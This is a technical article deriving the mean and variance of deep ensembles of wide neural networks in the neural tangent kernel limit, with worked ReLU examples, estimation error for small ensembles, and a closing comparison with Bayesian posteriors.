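# Epistemic Uncertainty from Ensembles of Randomly Initialised Networks in the Neural Tangent Kernel Limit

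## Ensembles, their disagreement, and the two kernels of a wide network

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that share one architecture and one training set and differ only in the randomness of their training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. Two networks that start from different random weights usually finish with nearly the same outputs on inputs close to the examples. Far from the examples, the training data does not constrain the outputs, so they differ more. Engineers use this disagreement to measure the model's uncertainty due to limited training data, for instance to flag unfamiliar inputs. For very wide networks, an exact formula gives the disagreement in terms of two functions of a pair of inputs, the kernels K and Θ.

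### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin of unknown bias to separate two reasons for being unsure. For example, suppose heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and every probability of heads p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any flips. After four flips with two heads, the variance of the next flip is 0.25. Of this, 0.214 is the average of p(1−p), the randomness of flipping a coin whose bias is p, and 0.036 is the variance of p itself, which reflects doubt about the coin's bias. After 400 flips with 200 heads, the total is still 0.25, but doubt about p accounts for only 0.0006 of it.

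The randomness of the flip is aleatoric uncertainty, or observation noise. It lies in the data themselves, and collecting more examples does not remove it. The doubt about p is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few examples and shrinks with more. The boundary between the two depends a little on the set-up. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, points out that measuring extra features of each input can lower the aleatoric part, since a label that looks random given x may be predictable given x and another feature.

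Epistemic uncertainty at an input x is also best described as shrinking with more data that bear on x, rather than with more data of any kind. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Inputs are either 0 or 1. At input 0 the labels are fair coin flips, and at input 1 the label always equals a hidden bit. If every training example is at input 0, the uncertainty at input 1 never shrinks, however many examples there are. It is still epistemic, because a single example at input 1 would reveal the bit. If even a small fraction η of the examples are at input 1, the uncertainty there decays geometrically, though it takes on the order of 1/η examples to fall noticeably.

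### The deep ensemble

The standard recipe for a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Practitioners already used the spread of several networks' predictions as a rough measure of uncertainty. The paper introduced a simple training procedure and compared its uncertainty estimates with those of approximate Bayesian methods. Each of M networks starts from independent random weights and trains separately on the whole training set, with the examples in its own random order. The recommended default is M = 5. Bagging, an older technique that trains each model on its own random resample of the data, made the results worse. A resample of N examples, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, and deep networks tend to do better with more data. Random starting weights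 and ordering gave enough variety.

In their version each network outputs two numbers for an input x, a predicted mean μₘ(x) and a predicted noise variance σₘ²(x). The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means. Its total variance, after a line of rearrangement, is

the average of σₘ²(x) + the variance of μₘ(x) across the M networks,

which is the coin's split again: noise, plus doubt about the underlying function.

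The exact theory concerns a plainer ensemble. Each member outputs a single number fₘ(x) and minimises squared error, and the M outputs give a mean and a variance directly:

f̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x)

σ̂²(x) = (1/(M−1)) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a variance of this sort on a toy problem, 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, and found that it worked less well than a learned variance. This is expected when predicting the spread of new targets, because the disagreement among the fₘ excludes observation noise by construction. The disagreement is a candidate estimate of only the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

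As M grows, f̄(x) and σ̂²(x) approach the predictive mean and the predictive variance σ²(x), which are the mean and variance of a trained network's output over the random initialisation. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that σ̂²(x) follows a scaled chi-squared distribution for wide networks. With five networks, the standard deviation of σ̂²(x) is therefore about 71% of σ²(x).

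Young argues that ensemble disagreement, σ², tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty, and a linear model shows why. Let f(x) = θ·x, with starting weights of standard deviation α. Every step of gradient descent moves θ along some combination of the training inputs, so the part of θ orthogonal to all of them keeps its random starting value. Once the model fits the data exactly, the variance at x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x orthogonal to the training inputs. The variance is zero where the data determine the answer and positive where they do not, as a measure of ignorance should be. But its size also depends on α, which the programmer chooses, so doubling α quadruples the variance even when the data are unchanged.

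### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. If f is drawn from it, the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel k(x,x′) determine the process. The kernel is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and the mean is zero everywhere in what follows.

Suppose now that f takes the values Y at the N training inputs X. Write k(X,X) for the N×N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs and k(x,X) for the row of values between x and each of them. The posterior, meaning the distribution of f(x) given the data, follows from one observation. The difference

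r = f(x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ f(X)

has covariance k(x,X) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,X) = 0 with f(X), and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. Learning that f(X) = Y therefore leaves the distribution of r as it was, and f(x) is just r plus a known number. Hence

posterior mean = k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ Y

posterior variance = k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x)

For example, if there is one training point x₁ with target y₁, and k(x,x) = k(x₁,x₁) = 1 and k(x,x₁) = 0.6, then the posterior mean at x is 0.6 y₁ and the variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The variance depends on the training inputs but not on the targets, and it is zero at a training input. If the targets have observation noise with variance τ², k(X,X) becomes k(X,X) + τ²I in both formulas, where I is the identity matrix, and the variance stays above zero even at the training inputs.

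### A wide network before training

Consider a fully connected network with L hidden layers of n units each. The number n is the network's width. An input x of dimension d passes through

z¹(x) = (s/√d) W¹x + c b¹

zˡ⁺¹(x) = (s/√n) Wˡ⁺¹ρ(zˡ(x)) + c bˡ⁺¹, for l = 1, …, L

f(x) = zᴸ⁺¹(x)

Here ρ is the activation, a fixed non-linear function applied to each unit separately; the most common is the ReLU, ρ(u) = max(0,u). The entries of the weight matrices Wˡ and bias vectors bˡ are initialised as independent standard normal draws, and the constants s and c set the scale of the weights and biases. This is the NTK parameterisation, in which the factor 1/√n stands outside the weights. The standard parameterisation instead puts it into the variance of the initial weights. Both give the same distribution over functions at initialisation, but their gradients have different scales, so they train differently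 unless the learning rates are adjusted.

Before training, the output of a network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = (s/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ ρ(zⱼ(x)) + c b,

where vⱼ is the output weight of hidden unit j. Over the random draw of the weights, the n terms of the sum are independent, identically distributed and zero on average. The central limit theorem makes their sum Gaussian as n grows, and the factor 1/√n keeps its variance fixed. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs at any finite list of inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal worked this out for a single hidden layer in the 1990s. The covariance is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel K, and the process is a statement about untrained networks only.

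For deeper networks Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, repeat the argument layer by layer, letting one layer become infinitely wide before turning to the next. The kernel of each layer then follows from that of the layer before:

K¹(x,x′) = s² x·x′/d + c²

Kˡ⁺¹(x,x′) = s² E[ρ(u)ρ(v)] + c²

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with the covariance that Kˡ assigns to x and x′, and K is the kernel of the final layer. Real layers do not become wide one at a time, and at any finite width the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, so it takes a further proof to show that the errors do not build up. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, supply it for hidden layers that all grow together. They ask only that the activation grow no faster than a straight line, |ρ(u)| ≤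 a + m|u| for some constants a and m, which the ReLU satisfies.

### The tangent kernel and the first-order network

K describes where networks start. Training needs a different kernel. Suppose a network trains on one example x′, where its output is too high by r. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −ηr∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight and bias. To first order, the output at some other input x then changes by −ηrΘ(x,x′), with

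Θ(x,x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

This inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A large value means that a correction at x′ carries over strongly to x. With all N examples, squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the output at x obeys

dfₜ(x)/dt = −Θₜ(x,X)(fₜ(X) − Y).

The equation holds at any width. It is hard to solve because Θₜ depends on the current weights, so it differs between random initialisations and changes during training.

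Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both difficulties disappear as the width goes to infinity. At initialisation Θ converges to the same deterministic kernel for every random start, and during training it stays constant. The convergence follows from the law of large numbers, because in a network with one hidden layer Θ is an average over n units of independent terms (plus a constant if there is a bias). Θ stays constant during training because each weight moves very little. The derivative of the output with respect to a single output weight is of order 1/√n. If each of the n output weights moves by about 1/√n, their contributions of size 1/n add up to a change of order one in the output, which is enough to fit the data. The incoming weights of a hidden unit also move very little, so the unit's response to inputs and its derivatives hardly change, and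 neither does Θ.

A network whose derivatives stay fixed is its own first-order Taylor expansion in the weights θ:

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θₜ − θ₀).

This expansion is linear in the weights but still as non-linear in x as the activation makes it. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that the gap between a real network and its expansion is of order 1/√n or smaller throughout training. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and measured the relative change in Θ. It shrank with width at close to 1/n, faster than the bound.

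The theorems about constancy make stronger assumptions about the activation than the result about K does. Both papers require its derivative to vary smoothly, so their constancy proofs do not cover networks with the ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero. Jacot and colleagues remark that the condition makes the proofs easier and does not seem strictly necessary, and the ReLU experiments of 2019 support this.

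More seriously, the hidden layers learn nothing new in this limit, because each hidden unit stays within a vanishing distance of its random initial state. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, called it unclear whether the best deep networks train this way, and cited evidence that the regime may matter mainly early in training and in the outermost layers. At finite width, Θ also differs between initialisations, which is a further source of disagreement among ensemble members.

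### The last layer's share

Θ is a sum over all the weights, so it splits into a sum over layers. Take the output layer. The derivative of f(x) with respect to the output weight vⱼ is (s/√n)ρ(zⱼᴸ(x)), and with respect to the output bias it is c. The output layer therefore contributes

(s²/n) Σⱼ ρ(zⱼᴸ(x)) ρ(zⱼᴸ(x′)) + c²,

and as the width grows the average over units becomes an expectation, leaving s²E[ρ(u)ρ(v)] + c². That is K(x,x′), term for term. The agreement is no accident. The initial output is the sum of the same derivatives, each multiplied by an independent standard normal weight, and the covariance of such a sum is the inner product of the derivatives.

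Everything else in Θ comes from the earlier layers. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write that share simply as Θ − K. It is an inner product of gradients too, so it is a legitimate covariance function in its own right. It also obeys a recursion. If Θˡ is the tangent kernel of the network cut off at layer l, then

Θˡ⁺¹(x,x′) = Kˡ⁺¹(x,x′) + s² Θˡ(x,x′) E[ρ′(u)ρ′(v)], starting from Θ¹ = K¹,

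where ρ′ is the derivative of the activation and u and v are as before. The second term is the learning that the earlier layers do, passed up through one more layer.

### Both kernels for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network

For the ReLU the expectations have closed forms. The simplest case has one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = √(2/n) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x),

where all weights start as standard normal draws and all inputs have length one. Both kernels then depend only on the angle φ between x and x′.

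The earlier layer's share takes two lines. The derivative of f(x) with respect to the incoming weights wⱼ is √(2/n) vⱼ x if wⱼ·x is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives at x and x′ and averaging over units gives 2 cos φ times the probability that a random direction w has a positive product with both inputs. Each input accepts a half-circle of directions in the plane of x and x′, the two half-circles overlap in an angle π − φ, and so the probability is (π−φ)/2π. The share is cos φ (π−φ)/π. For K one needs 2E[max(0,w·x) max(0,w·x′)], an integral over the same overlap. The results, which Bietti and Mairal state in an equivalent form, are

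K(x,x′) = (sin φ + (π−φ) cos φ)/π

Θ(x,x′) = K(x,x′) + cos φ (π−φ)/π

At φ = 0 these give K(x,x) = 1 and Θ(x,x) = 2, so the two layers contribute equally there.

| Angle φ | K | Earlier layer's share, Θ − K | Θ | Θ(x,x′)/Θ(x′,x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 30° | 0.881 | 0.722 | 1.603 | 0.801 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.333 | 0.942 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
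| 120° | 0.109 | −0.167 | −0.058 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fraction of a correction at x′ that carries over to x when the network trains on x′ alone. At 60°, the outputs of untrained networks have a correlation of 0.61, but only 0.47 of a correction carries over. At 120°, a training step that raises the output at x′ slightly lowers it at x. Near φ = 0, K is approximately 1 − φ²/2, which has a rounded peak, while Θ is approximately 2 − φ/π, which comes to a point. Bietti and Mairal trace this point to the gradients of the first layer and show that it makes the functions Θ can produce less smooth than those of K.

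Constants vary between papers. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) also rescales the first layer, which multiplies both kernels by the same factor and leaves the last column of the table unchanged.

### What the limit assumes

In the NTK limit, the output of a trained network at x is Gaussian over initialisations, with a mean and variance determined by the kernels K and Θ and the training data. This result depends on four assumptions.

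1. Squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the first-order expansion still describes a wide network, but the training equation has no closed-form solution and one has to integrate it numerically.
2. Gradient flow on the full training set, run until it converges. With no random ordering of examples, the starting weights are the only source of disagreement. Ordinary gradient descent has the same limit if the step size stays below 2/(λ₁+λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ(X,X).
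3. The NTK parameterisation. The 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues extends the results to the usual parameterisation, with a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
4. Infinite width, with the depth and the number of training points N held fixed. In the same paper's experiments the gap between a network and its expansion narrowed as the width grew and widened as the training set grew, so a width that is ample for a hundred examples may be too small for fifty thousand.

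The formulas also require Θ(X,X) to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is when the inputs are distinct and of unit length, and the network has biases, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation.

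## Deriving the mean and variance of trained networks

In the NTK limit, the kernel Θ is the same for every network and stays fixed during training. Training then follows a linear differential equation, whose exact solution gives a trained network's output in terms of its output before training. The outputs of untrained networks follow a Gaussian process with covariance K, so we can derive the mean and variance of trained networks with ordinary algebra.

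### Solving the training equation

Let η be the learning rate, and write Θ without arguments for the N×N matrix Θ(X,X). Under gradient flow on the squared error, the outputs at the training inputs and at any other input x change at the rates

dfₜ(X)/dt = −ηΘ(fₜ(X) − Y)

dfₜ(x)/dt = −ηΘ(x,X)(fₜ(X) − Y)

The equation for the training inputs contains no other unknown, so one can solve it by itself. Let rₜ = fₜ(X) − Y be the vector of errors. Since Y is constant, drₜ/dt = −ηΘrₜ. If Θ were a single number, the errors would decay exponentially, and the same holds for a matrix:

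rₜ = e^(−ηΘt) r₀

Θ is symmetric, so it has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and the matrix exponential multiplies the part of the error along each one by e^(−ηλt), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, the error goes to zero as t increases, and the network fits every target.

The right-hand side of the equation for x is now a known function of time. The integral of ηe^(−ηΘs) from s = 0 to t is Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘt)), and therefore

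fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘt))(Y − f₀(X))

Here Y − f₀(X) is the vector of initial errors on the training set, I − e^(−ηΘt) gives the fraction corrected by time t, and Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹ extends these corrections to x. The inverse accounts for overlap between training points. If two training inputs nearly coincide, a step that corrects one mostly corrects the other too, and without Θ⁻¹ the formula would count that correction twice.

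Ordinary gradient descent has the same solution with (I − ηΘ)ⁱ in place of the exponential after i steps.

The derivation needs squared error because the gradient of that loss with respect to the outputs is the error itself, which is linear in the outputs. For other losses, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) approximates the distribution of trained networks by linearising the loss gradient around the fit that a network with zero initial output would reach. The trained output is then, as with squared error, a linear function of the initial output plus a constant, so the distribution is approximately Gaussian.

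As t goes to infinity the exponential vanishes, leaving

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), with Q(x) = Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹

### The distribution over initialisations

He and colleagues separate this solution into a part that every network shares and a part that depends on the random start:

f∞(x) = Q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X)]

Q(x) depends only on Θ, so it is the same for all networks. The bracket is a weighted sum of initial outputs, which are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K. The trained output is therefore Gaussian too. Its mean is Q(x)Y, and its variance follows from the rule Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A,B):

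σ²(x) = K(x,x) + Q(x)K(X,X)Q(x)ᵀ − 2Q(x)K(X,x)

K(x,x) is the variance of the untrained outputs at x. Q(x)K(X,X)Q(x)ᵀ is the variance of the corrections that training makes at x, which differ because the networks start with different errors at the training inputs. The covariance term −2Q(x)K(X,x) usually makes the total smaller. A network that starts too high at the training inputs tends to start too high at nearby inputs as well, so the correction removes some of the initial randomness.

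The same steps give the covariance between the trained outputs at two inputs:

Σ(x,x′) = K(x,x′) + Q(x)K(X,X)Q(x′)ᵀ − Q(x)K(X,x′) − Q(x′)K(X,x)

Because K and Θ are different kernels, σ² is not in general the posterior variance of any Gaussian process. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter expression for the ensemble variance, Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹Θ(X,x), but it holds only if each network includes an additional random function. Both expressions require inverting an N×N matrix, which is impractical for large training sets.

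Lee and colleagues (2019) prove that the distribution of a trained network's output converges to this Gaussian as the width grows. This does not guarantee that the variance converges, because a few very unusual initialisations can dominate the variance while hardly affecting the distribution. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) proves that the variance also converges for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation. It does so by bounding the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. Their standard deviations cannot differ by more than this distance. The squared distance is at most of order log n/n at width n, plus a term for unusual initialisations that grows like t⁸ with training time t but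 falls quickly with width. The result covers training times that grow as any power of n, but not unlimited training at a fixed width. The proof does not cover the ReLU, though Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for it too.

Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units on 128 examples, and recorded their outputs at points on the line between two training inputs. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the curves predicted by the formula throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks on four points of the unit circle and found that the spread was close to the prediction even at a width of 50.

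### One training point

The formula is easy to evaluate by hand for the same bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer as before, with inputs of length one and a single training input x₁ with target y. Then K(x₁,x₁) = 1 and Θ(x₁,x₁) = 2, so Q(x) is a single number q = Θ(x,x₁)/2. The mean at x is qy, and the variance is

σ²(x) = 1 + q² − 2qK(x,x₁)

At an angle of 30° from x₁, K is 0.881 and Θ is 1.603, so q = 0.801 and the variance is 1 + 0.642 − 1.412 = 0.230. At 60°, K is 0.609 and q is 0.471, so the variance is 1 + 0.222 − 0.574 = 0.648. At 90°, K is 0.318 and q is 0.159, so the variance is 1 + 0.025 − 0.101 = 0.924.

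| Angle from x₁ | Mean | Variance before training | Variance after training | Standard deviation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.801y | 1 | 0.230 | 0.480 |
| 60° | 0.471y | 1 | 0.648 | 0.805 |
| 90° | 0.159y | 1 | 0.924 | 0.961 |
| 120° | −0.029y | 1 | 1.007 | 1.004 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Near x₁, the variance is approximately (1 + 1/4π²)φ², with φ in radians, so the standard deviation is almost equal to the angle. At 10° (0.175 radians), the standard deviation is 0.173.

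At 120°, training makes the networks disagree slightly more than they did at the start, whereas conditioning a Gaussian process on data never increases its variance. This happens because the two kernels have opposite signs at that angle. K is 0.109, so a network that starts too high at x₁ tends to start a little high at x. Θ is −0.058, so when training pulls the output at x₁ down, it pushes the output at x up, further from the average. The effect is small in this example, but it means that adding a training point can increase the variance at other inputs.

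The covariance formula also gives a result that the variances alone do not show. Take two inputs x and x′ that lie 60° from x₁ on opposite sides, so that they are 120° apart. Before training their outputs have a covariance of 0.109. Afterwards it is

0.109 + 0.222 − 0.574 = −0.243,

a correlation of −0.37. A network that ends up high on one side of x₁ now tends to be low on the other. The reason is that x and x′ are equally far from x₁, so training adds the same correction to both outputs and leaves their difference untouched. The variance of f(x) − f(x′) is 1.782 before training and 1.782 after it. The training point has removed part of what the networks disagreed about, the overall level around x₁, but nothing of their disagreement about which side is higher.

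### Stopping before convergence

Most networks do not train until the error is exactly zero. The formulas still hold at time t if one replaces Q(x) everywhere by

Qₜ(x) = Θ(x,X)Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηΘt))

At t = 0 the mean is zero and the variance is K(x,x). The covariance matrix of the outputs on the training inputs at time t is e^(−ηΘt)K(X,X)e^(−ηΘt), which shrinks to zero as training goes on. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), which studies learning to act from a fixed log of past decisions, uses this time-dependent mean and covariance to describe ensembles.

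In the one-point example, the error at x₁ has halved and q has reached half its final value when ηt = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. The variance is then 0.25 at x₁ and 0.769 at 60°, compared with 0 and 0.648 at convergence.

With many training points, different parts of the disagreement disappear at very different speeds, because each eigenvector of Θ has its own rate. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, with the loss averaged over the images, as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the corresponding errors halve in about 15, 640 and 890 units of time. The first eigenvector is nearly constant over the images, so training quickly removes errors shared by all of them. Errors that differ between images take more than forty times as long to halve, even along the second of the 512 eigenvectors.

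Geifman et al. (2020) show in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that the time to learn a component of frequency k grows like kᵈ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases, when the data cover a sphere in d dimensions. Doubling the frequency therefore multiplies the training time by four in two dimensions and by about a thousand in ten.

The members of an early-stopped ensemble therefore disagree partly because training is unfinished. This part of σ² is largest for fine detail and can be present even at the training inputs. Longer training would remove it without new data, so it does not reflect a shortage of examples. The early-stopped variance combines this part with the variance due to limited data, and its size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

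### The targets do not affect the variance

At convergence the variance at every training input is zero. If x is the training input xᵢ, then Θ(xᵢ,X) is row i of the matrix Θ, and multiplying it by Θ⁻¹ gives a vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The three terms of σ² become K(xᵢ,xᵢ) + K(xᵢ,xᵢ) − 2K(xᵢ,xᵢ) = 0. Every network passes through yᵢ, whether yᵢ is accurate or mostly noise. If the target in the one-point example is wrong by ε, all the networks reproduce the error at x₁ and the mean at 60° is off by 0.471ε, but the variance does not change at either input.

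The variance σ²(x) does not depend on the targets Y, which enter only the part of the solution that all networks share. Two training sets with the same inputs therefore give the same variance everywhere, even if the targets lie on a straight line in one and are random numbers in the other.

The variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so someone deciding which inputs to label next can compute how much each candidate would reduce it before obtaining any labels. But the variance can be low where the networks are wrong. If the true function has a sharp spike between two training inputs that are close together, the networks agree there, because both neighbours constrain them, and they are all wrong. Labels that are far more erratic than expected do not raise the variance either, although they would make a person less confident about the gaps between the data.

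The variance is exactly independent of the targets Y only in the NTK limit and for a training time fixed in advance. If training stops when held-out error stops improving, the targets affect the variance through the stopping time. At finite width they also affect it directly, because Q(x), which multiplies Y, differs between networks.

The variance formula does not contain the targets, so the variance does not share their units. Recording the targets in millimetres instead of metres makes the mean a thousand times larger but leaves σ² the same. As in a linear model, the size of the initial outputs sets the scale of the variance. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies K, Θ and σ² by α² but leaves Q(x) and the mean unchanged. The variance can therefore rank inputs from less to more uncertain without adjustment, but using it as an error bar requires first choosing α to suit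 the targets.

### Rays through the training inputs

In an ensemble of converged ReLU networks without biases, the variance is zero at every positive multiple of every training input, so it does not grow with distance from the training data in every direction, contrary to a common description. The ReLU satisfies max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for every positive c. Without biases, the factor c passes through every layer, so f(cx) = cf(x) whatever the weights are. All converged members output the same y at a training input x₁, so they all output 100y at 100x₁. This does not depend on the NTK limit, because f(cx) = cf(x) holds for each network at any width.

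The kernels have the corresponding property. Bietti and Mairal write Θ for the network with one hidden layer as ‖x‖‖x′‖ times a function of the angle. Geifman and colleagues prove that Θ scales in this way at any depth, and *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) gives the same form for K. It follows that Q(cx) = cQ(x) and

σ²(cx) = c²σ²(x)

In directions that the training data do not cover, the variance grows with the square of the input's length. In the one-point example, an input of length 10 has a variance of 92.4 at a right angle to x₁ and zero in the direction of x₁.

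Because the variance is zero along the ray through each training input, the ensemble can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Halving every pixel value of a training photograph gives an input on the same ray, so the ensemble is certain about it. An input a thousand times larger than anything in the training set, perhaps from a faulty sensor, also gets zero variance if it points in the same direction as a training input.

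Biases break the pattern because, as Mosig García and colleagues note, adding a bias to each hidden unit is equivalent to appending a constant 1 to the input. The inputs x₁ and 10x₁ become (x₁, 1) and (10x₁, 1), which do not point in the same direction. If the biases start on the same scale as the weights and the rest of the example is unchanged, training reduces the variance from 5 to 0.48 at 2x₁ and from 101 to 36.3 at 10x₁. Even with biases, the variance at 10x₁ is therefore well below that of an input of length 10 at a right angle to x₁, which is 90.9 after training.

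The ray property also limits which data a bias-free network can fit. If the training set contains both x₁ and 2x₁, and the second target is not twice the first, no choice of weights fits both targets. The matrix Θ is then not invertible and the formulas do not apply. Mosig García and colleagues cite a proof that, for non-polynomial activations, Θ is invertible if no two training inputs are proportional to each other. Scaling all inputs to the same length avoids the conflict, since each ray then contains only one possible input, but it discards any information in the lengths.

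K(x,x) grows with the length of x because the ReLU has no upper limit. For tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, K(x,x) cannot exceed s² + c² however long x is, where s and c are the scales of the weights and biases.

### Estimating the variance from M networks

The formula describes infinitely many networks, and practitioners train a handful. Because the outputs of M trained networks at x are independent Gaussian draws, the sample variance σ̂²(x) follows the scaled chi-squared distribution that Zanger and colleagues give:

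σ²(x) · χ²(M−1)/(M−1),

where χ²(M−1) is a chi-squared variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom, that is, the sum of the squares of M − 1 independent standard normal variables. Such a variable has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). The estimate is therefore correct on average, and its relative standard error is √(2/(M−1)).

| Number of networks M | Relative standard error | Range that contains 90% of estimates |
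|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.18σ² to 2.37σ² |
| 10 | 47% | 0.37σ² to 1.88σ² |
| 201 | 10% | 0.84σ² to 1.17σ² |

With five networks, the largest plausible estimate of the variance is about thirteen times the smallest. The estimate is right on average, but its distribution is skewed, so it falls below the true variance 59% of the time.

These errors affect the ranking of inputs by variance as well as the estimates themselves. Suppose that one input has a true variance of 0.648 and another has 0.924, the values at 60° and 90° in the example, and that their trained outputs are uncorrelated. An ensemble of five gives the first input the higher estimate in 37% of cases, and an ensemble of ten does so in about 30%. Small ensembles can reliably separate inputs whose variances differ by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of one and a half.

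The mean prediction of an ensemble of M networks has a standard error of σ(x)/√M. At 60° in the example, five networks give a mean of 0.471y with a standard error of 0.36. If y = 1, the standard error is about three quarters of the mean.

Networks with several outputs give a more precise estimate of the variance. Zanger and colleagues prove that in the NTK limit the outputs of one network are independent of each other, even though they share all the hidden layers. The outputs also have the same variance, because the variance does not depend on the targets, so one can average their sample variances. Five networks with ten outputs each provide 40 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for a single output, and the relative standard error falls from 71% to 22%. They call the independence an artefact of the limit, in which hidden layers do not learn features, so practical networks will gain less.

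### Data augmentation makes the average symmetric

Many problems have symmetries, such as a diagnosis that should not change when the microscope slide is rotated. A model is equivariant if transforming the input transforms its output in the matching way, and invariant if the output stays the same. Engineers either build the symmetry into the architecture or use data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of every training example. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that, for an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, full augmentation makes the mean exactly equivariant at every input and every moment of training, although the individual networks are not equivariant. This is surprising because one would expect augmentation to teach the symmetry only approximately, and only near the training data.

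The proof is short for fully connected networks and rotations of an image by 90°. Such a rotation g only rearranges the pixels, so it preserves lengths and inner products. K and Θ depend only on these, so K(gx,gx′) = K(x,x′) and Θ(gx,gx′) = Θ(x,x′). Rotating the test input is therefore equivalent to rotating every training input in the opposite direction. With full augmentation, that only reorders the training set, which already contains the rotated copies with the same targets. The order affects neither the mean Qₜ(x)Y nor the variance σ², so both are the same at x and at gx.

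With M networks the symmetry is approximate. The difference between the ensemble's averages at x and gx has mean zero and variance 2(σ²(x) − Σ(x,gx))/M. In the one-point example, a reflection that leaves x₁ in place maps the training set to itself, so augmentation would add nothing. The reflection swaps the two inputs 60° to either side of x₁, and the mean is 0.471y at both. The difference between a single network's outputs at these inputs has variance 1.782, or a standard deviation of 1.33. The standard deviation is 0.60 for the average of five networks and 0.13 for the average of a hundred.

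Gerken and Kessel tested the result on a model of magnetic spins on a grid, on images of clothing and on slides of human tissue. The averages became more symmetric as the ensembles and the networks grew, and small ensembles were competitive with other ways of obtaining the symmetry. Augmentation can include only finitely many angles, so continuous rotations leave a further error, which they bound.

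## Is the ensemble a Bayesian posterior?

The variance of trained networks over random initialisations resembles the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, in that both start from the spread of functions before any data and shrink near the training inputs. For an ordinary deep ensemble the two differ, because the ensemble variance depends on two kernels, whereas the posterior variance depends on one. If they were equal, σ² would be the uncertainty that remains after applying Bayes' rule to a stated prior.

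### Two kernels in place of one

In a Gaussian process, a single kernel k sets both the prior spread of functions and the weights k(x,X)k(X,X)⁻¹ used to predict at x from the data. In a wide network, the initial spread comes from K, while the weights Q(x) come from Θ. If Θ were a constant multiple of K, the constant would cancel in Q(x), the variance formula would reduce to K(x,x) − K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹K(X,x), and every trained network would be an exact draw from a posterior. Lee and colleagues observed in 2019 that the posterior interpretation fails otherwise.

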